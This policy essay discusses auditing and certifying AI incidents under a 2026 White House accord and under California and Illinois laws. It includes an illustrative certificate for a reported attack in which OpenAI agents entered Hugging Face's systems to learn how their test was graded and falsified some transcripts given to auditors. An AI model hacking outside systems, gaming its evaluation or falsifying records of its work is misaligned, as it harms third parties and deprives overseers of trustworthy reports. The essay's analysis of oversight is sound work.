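Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), they promised four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the auditor's reports. None of the layers includes a duty to publish those reports.

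Each company hires its own auditor. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a meeting with the administration on 3 December to hire auditors by 31 December and to aim for a first board committee meeting by 31 January 2027. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to set standards, so they will help write the rules for their own audits.

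The Accord is relevant to the kind of conduct behind the 2026 incidents, because the controls are supposed to stop models from hacking outside systems. An auditor could therefore treat the Hugging Face attack as evidence that OpenAI's controls had failed. But the auditor's job is to assess the controls, and nothing requires a certified account of the attack. The Accord also creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* points out.

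California's governor signed two laws on auditors on 9 September. SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for "independent verification organizations" that can show expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers don't have to hire one, but those that do may choose the verifier and pay it reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

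AB 1405 applies more widely. From January 2029, only auditors on a state registry may conduct a "covered AI audit", which both laws define as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Reconstructing an attack is probably not a covered audit. But METR might need to register if it wanted to certify that a developer had followed the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires.

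Each audit report under AB 1405 must describe its scope, results and limitations, and whether the company followed its own safety standards, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The auditor must also sign and date a statement, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes as confirming that the auditor followed the law's requirements for conducting the audit. A certificate for an incident would have to go further, because an auditor can follow every rule and still reach a wrong conclusion.

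Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the public could not expect the industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). This concern is reasonable because two auditors who use different standards could both give a company a clean report and mean different things by it.

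California may soon go further. A later executive order moved the deadline for SB 813's criteria up to 1 May 2027. (Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the new date for opening the registry. The later date fits better with its statement that the order moved some deadlines up by about a year.) The order also asked officials to advise by 16 November on placing verifiers inside AI companies and on extending incident reports to cases where developers lose control of a model. If the state did both, people on site could investigate such an incident, but they would still need a mandate to certify their findings.

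Illinois's SB 315 requires annual safety audits from 2028. These audits are a good way to check whether a company keeps its logs properly, but they are slow for investigating a specific incident, such as an agent attacking somebody in July. Unless the state assigns the auditors, developers will presumably choose and pay them.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits, has proposed four "AI assurance levels". Auditors at the lowest level have limited time and access, much as outside evaluators have had so far. Auditors at the highest level continuously verify a company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. AVERI regards the highest levels as goals that need further research. The levels are for auditing systems and practices, but an incident investigator could similarly state whether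 a finding would still hold if the developer had lied.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who appoints and pays the auditor | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work | The company | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026 |
| SB 813 | Controls, processes and systems; sets criteria for verifiers | The company, if it wants an audit | Voluntary; criteria due by 1 May 2027 |
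| AB 1405 | The same kind of audit; sets rules for all auditors | The company, if it wants an audit | Registration compulsory for auditors from 2029 |
| SB 315 | Safety audits | Presumably the company | Compulsory from 2028 |
| AVERI's levels | Systems and company practices | Depends on who adopts them | Proposal |

More rules are likely to follow. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that California's laws were a first step towards audit requirements. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent outside evaluation.

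### A model certificate for the Hugging Face attack

The certificate below is an illustration, and none of the bodies it names has signed it. The probabilities are judgements based on the public evidence. It names a certifier for a claim only where a body other than OpenAI had the competence and evidence to judge that claim.

| | 1. Break-in | 2. Falsified records | 3. Motive | 4. Cause in training |
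|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | Agents run by OpenAI entered Hugging Face's systems without permission between 11 and 13 July 2026 | Some agents falsified parts of the transcripts that OpenAI gave METR | Most of the attacking agents mainly wanted to learn how their test was graded | Rewards for cheating during training made the attack more likely |
| **Evidence** | Credentials and a server name that both companies found separately; transcripts; Hugging Face's logs | 96 transcripts in which a recorded command or result did not match what happened | The agents' reasoning; many had the right flags but did not submit them | OpenAI's statement that training had sometimes rewarded such conduct |
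| **Missing records** | Nearly all transcripts from before 7 July | The logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors used | Reruns of the main model; a full human check of the reasoning | Training data, reward records and retraining experiments |
| **Probability** | Almost certain (95–99%) | Almost certain (95–99%) | Likely (55–80%) | Not examined |
| **Confidence in the evidence** | High | High | Moderate | None stated |
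| **Certifier** | Hugging Face for the entry; METR and Redwood for the link to OpenAI | METR and Redwood | METR and Redwood | None |
| **Dissent** | None known | OpenAI reports no effect on the logs its graders and monitors see | OpenAI describes a search for the test's solutions | None, because nobody has certified the claim |

A real certificate would also include a version number, the date of the latest evidence and the terms of access. In this case, readers would need to know that OpenAI set the period under investigation and could redact the report, and that METR believed the redactions had removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

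The first claim names OpenAI but no particular model. METR attributed the attack to two models but could not rule out that a small part of the activity came from other models. Naming the two models would have made the claim less certain, and Hugging Face could tell whom to hold responsible without their names.

The second claim is only that some records were falsified. Certifying that the falsification was limited to about 7 per cent of the transcripts would be much harder, because that figure is a minimum. METR has some reason to think the tampering was small, since an agent had to prepare it in steps that stayed visible in its transcript. That might justify a finding, with moderate confidence, that extensive tampering is unlikely.

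The third claim gets a lower probability because it depends partly on an AI model's labels, which the researchers lacked time to check carefully. Readers can check even less, because METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 raw excerpts from the agents' chains of thought and OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty. The dissent matters here because a reader who accepts OpenAI's explanation might recommend a different fix.

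The fourth claim has no certifier because no outsider has examined the training. If the certificate left this claim out, readers might assume that the investigators had considered training and dismissed it.

### How certificates mislead

Readers may take a certificate to cover more than it does. They can easily read "audited" as "safe", and "nothing came to our attention" as "nothing happened". The Australian press similarly reported OpenAI's statement of "no evidence" of access to patient records as a flat denial. A certificate should therefore state the most important question it does not answer, next to the claim and in the same type size.

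California's SB 813 creates an incentive to make such mistakes worse. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the law makes the fact of an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. A company that expects a lawsuit therefore has reason to get an audit and to choose an undemanding auditor. Courts could reduce this incentive by asking what the auditor tested and found before giving the audit any weight.

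The best evidence on auditors paid by the companies they audit comes from pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system in an experiment published in 2013. They randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had engineers repeat a sample of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

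Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit on particles in smoke, when 59 per cent actually did. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass, and the factories they inspected reduced their pollution. The researchers introduced several changes together, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the payments alone. A smoke reading is also much easier to repeat than a judgement about an agent's motives.

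SB 813 forbids paying a verifier by result, but a verifier can still hope that a satisfied company will hire it again. AB 1405 helps somewhat by barring auditors from evaluating their own earlier work or seeking a job with the company during the audit. Neither law lets the state assign auditors. For serious incidents, a government could charge developers a levy and pick the certifier itself. The government would need more qualified people to choose from than there are today, since choosing at random between two organisations offers little protection.

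People can also keep repeating a certified finding after it has been corrected. In 2020, the information scientist Jodi Schneider and colleagues published a study of citations to a clinical trial report that a medical journal had retracted in 2008 for falsified data. Of the 112 post-retraction citations they could examine, 107 did not mention the retraction. Similarly, though on a smaller scale, Anthropic withdrew its explanation that Claude had believed it was in a simulation, and The Next Web later repeated the explanation.

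Finally, readers may take a refusal to certify as a denial. Financial auditors deal with this by using different names for different outcomes. An adverse opinion means that the accounts are seriously wrong, while a disclaimer of opinion means that the auditor could not get enough evidence to judge. An incident certifier could use three labels for the claims it does not certify:

- **Not examined:** the certifier did not investigate the claim.
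- **Not established:** it investigated, but the evidence did not meet the standard.
- **Found false:** the evidence against the claim met the standard.

A certifier should give a reason for each label. Otherwise a cautious certifier could label every awkward question "not examined", and readers could not tell whether the developer had refused access or the certifier had never asked for it.

### Revising or withdrawing a certificate

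SB 813 tells California to write procedures for suspending a verifier over misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor documentation or lapses in cybersecurity. It does not mention the reports that the verifier has already issued. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so somebody could re-examine them, but a certificate needs its own procedure for correction. One could work as follows, with the deadlines as starting points for discussion:

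1. The certificate lists in advance the kinds of evidence that would reopen each claim, and sets a date for a routine review.
2. Anyone may submit new evidence, including employees of the developer. The certifier acknowledges it within five working days.
3. If the evidence could move a claim to a lower band of probability, the certifier immediately marks that claim "under review". It does not wait until it has decided.
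4. People who did not sign the original claim examine the evidence and decide within 30 days. If they need longer, they publish the reason.
5. They confirm, amend or withdraw the claim. They amend it if the wording or probability has to change. They withdraw it if the claim no longer meets its standard, or if the records behind it prove unreliable.
6. A withdrawn claim becomes "not established". It becomes "found false" only if the evidence against it meets the standard too.
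7. The new version states what changed, why, and when the certifier first learned of the problem. The old version stays at the same address under a prominent notice.
8. The certifier tells the developer, the affected party, and any regulator or court known to have relied on the claim.

If a regulator suspends a certifier, another body should review all the certificates that certifier issued, starting with the most important. Withdrawing them all at once would be too harsh, because a certifier can have a conflict of interest in one case and have done sound work in the others.

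Anthropic's statements about its own incidents show how the third step could help. By 31 August the company was attributing the attacks partly to motivated reasoning, but it did not withdraw its July claim about Claude's beliefs until 9 September. Under this procedure, the claim would have gone under review as soon as the first experiments cast doubt on it, and anyone who looked it up in the meantime would have known not to rely on it.

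A developer could abuse this procedure by flooding a certifier with weak evidence to keep an unwelcome finding permanently under review. The certifier should therefore be able to reject submissions that repeat old material, and should publish a short reason when it does. A certifier that must admit its mistakes in public may also certify fewer findings. Regulators can discourage this by treating a prompt correction as a sign of competence, and by penalizing only certifiers that knew about a mistake and didn't correct it.
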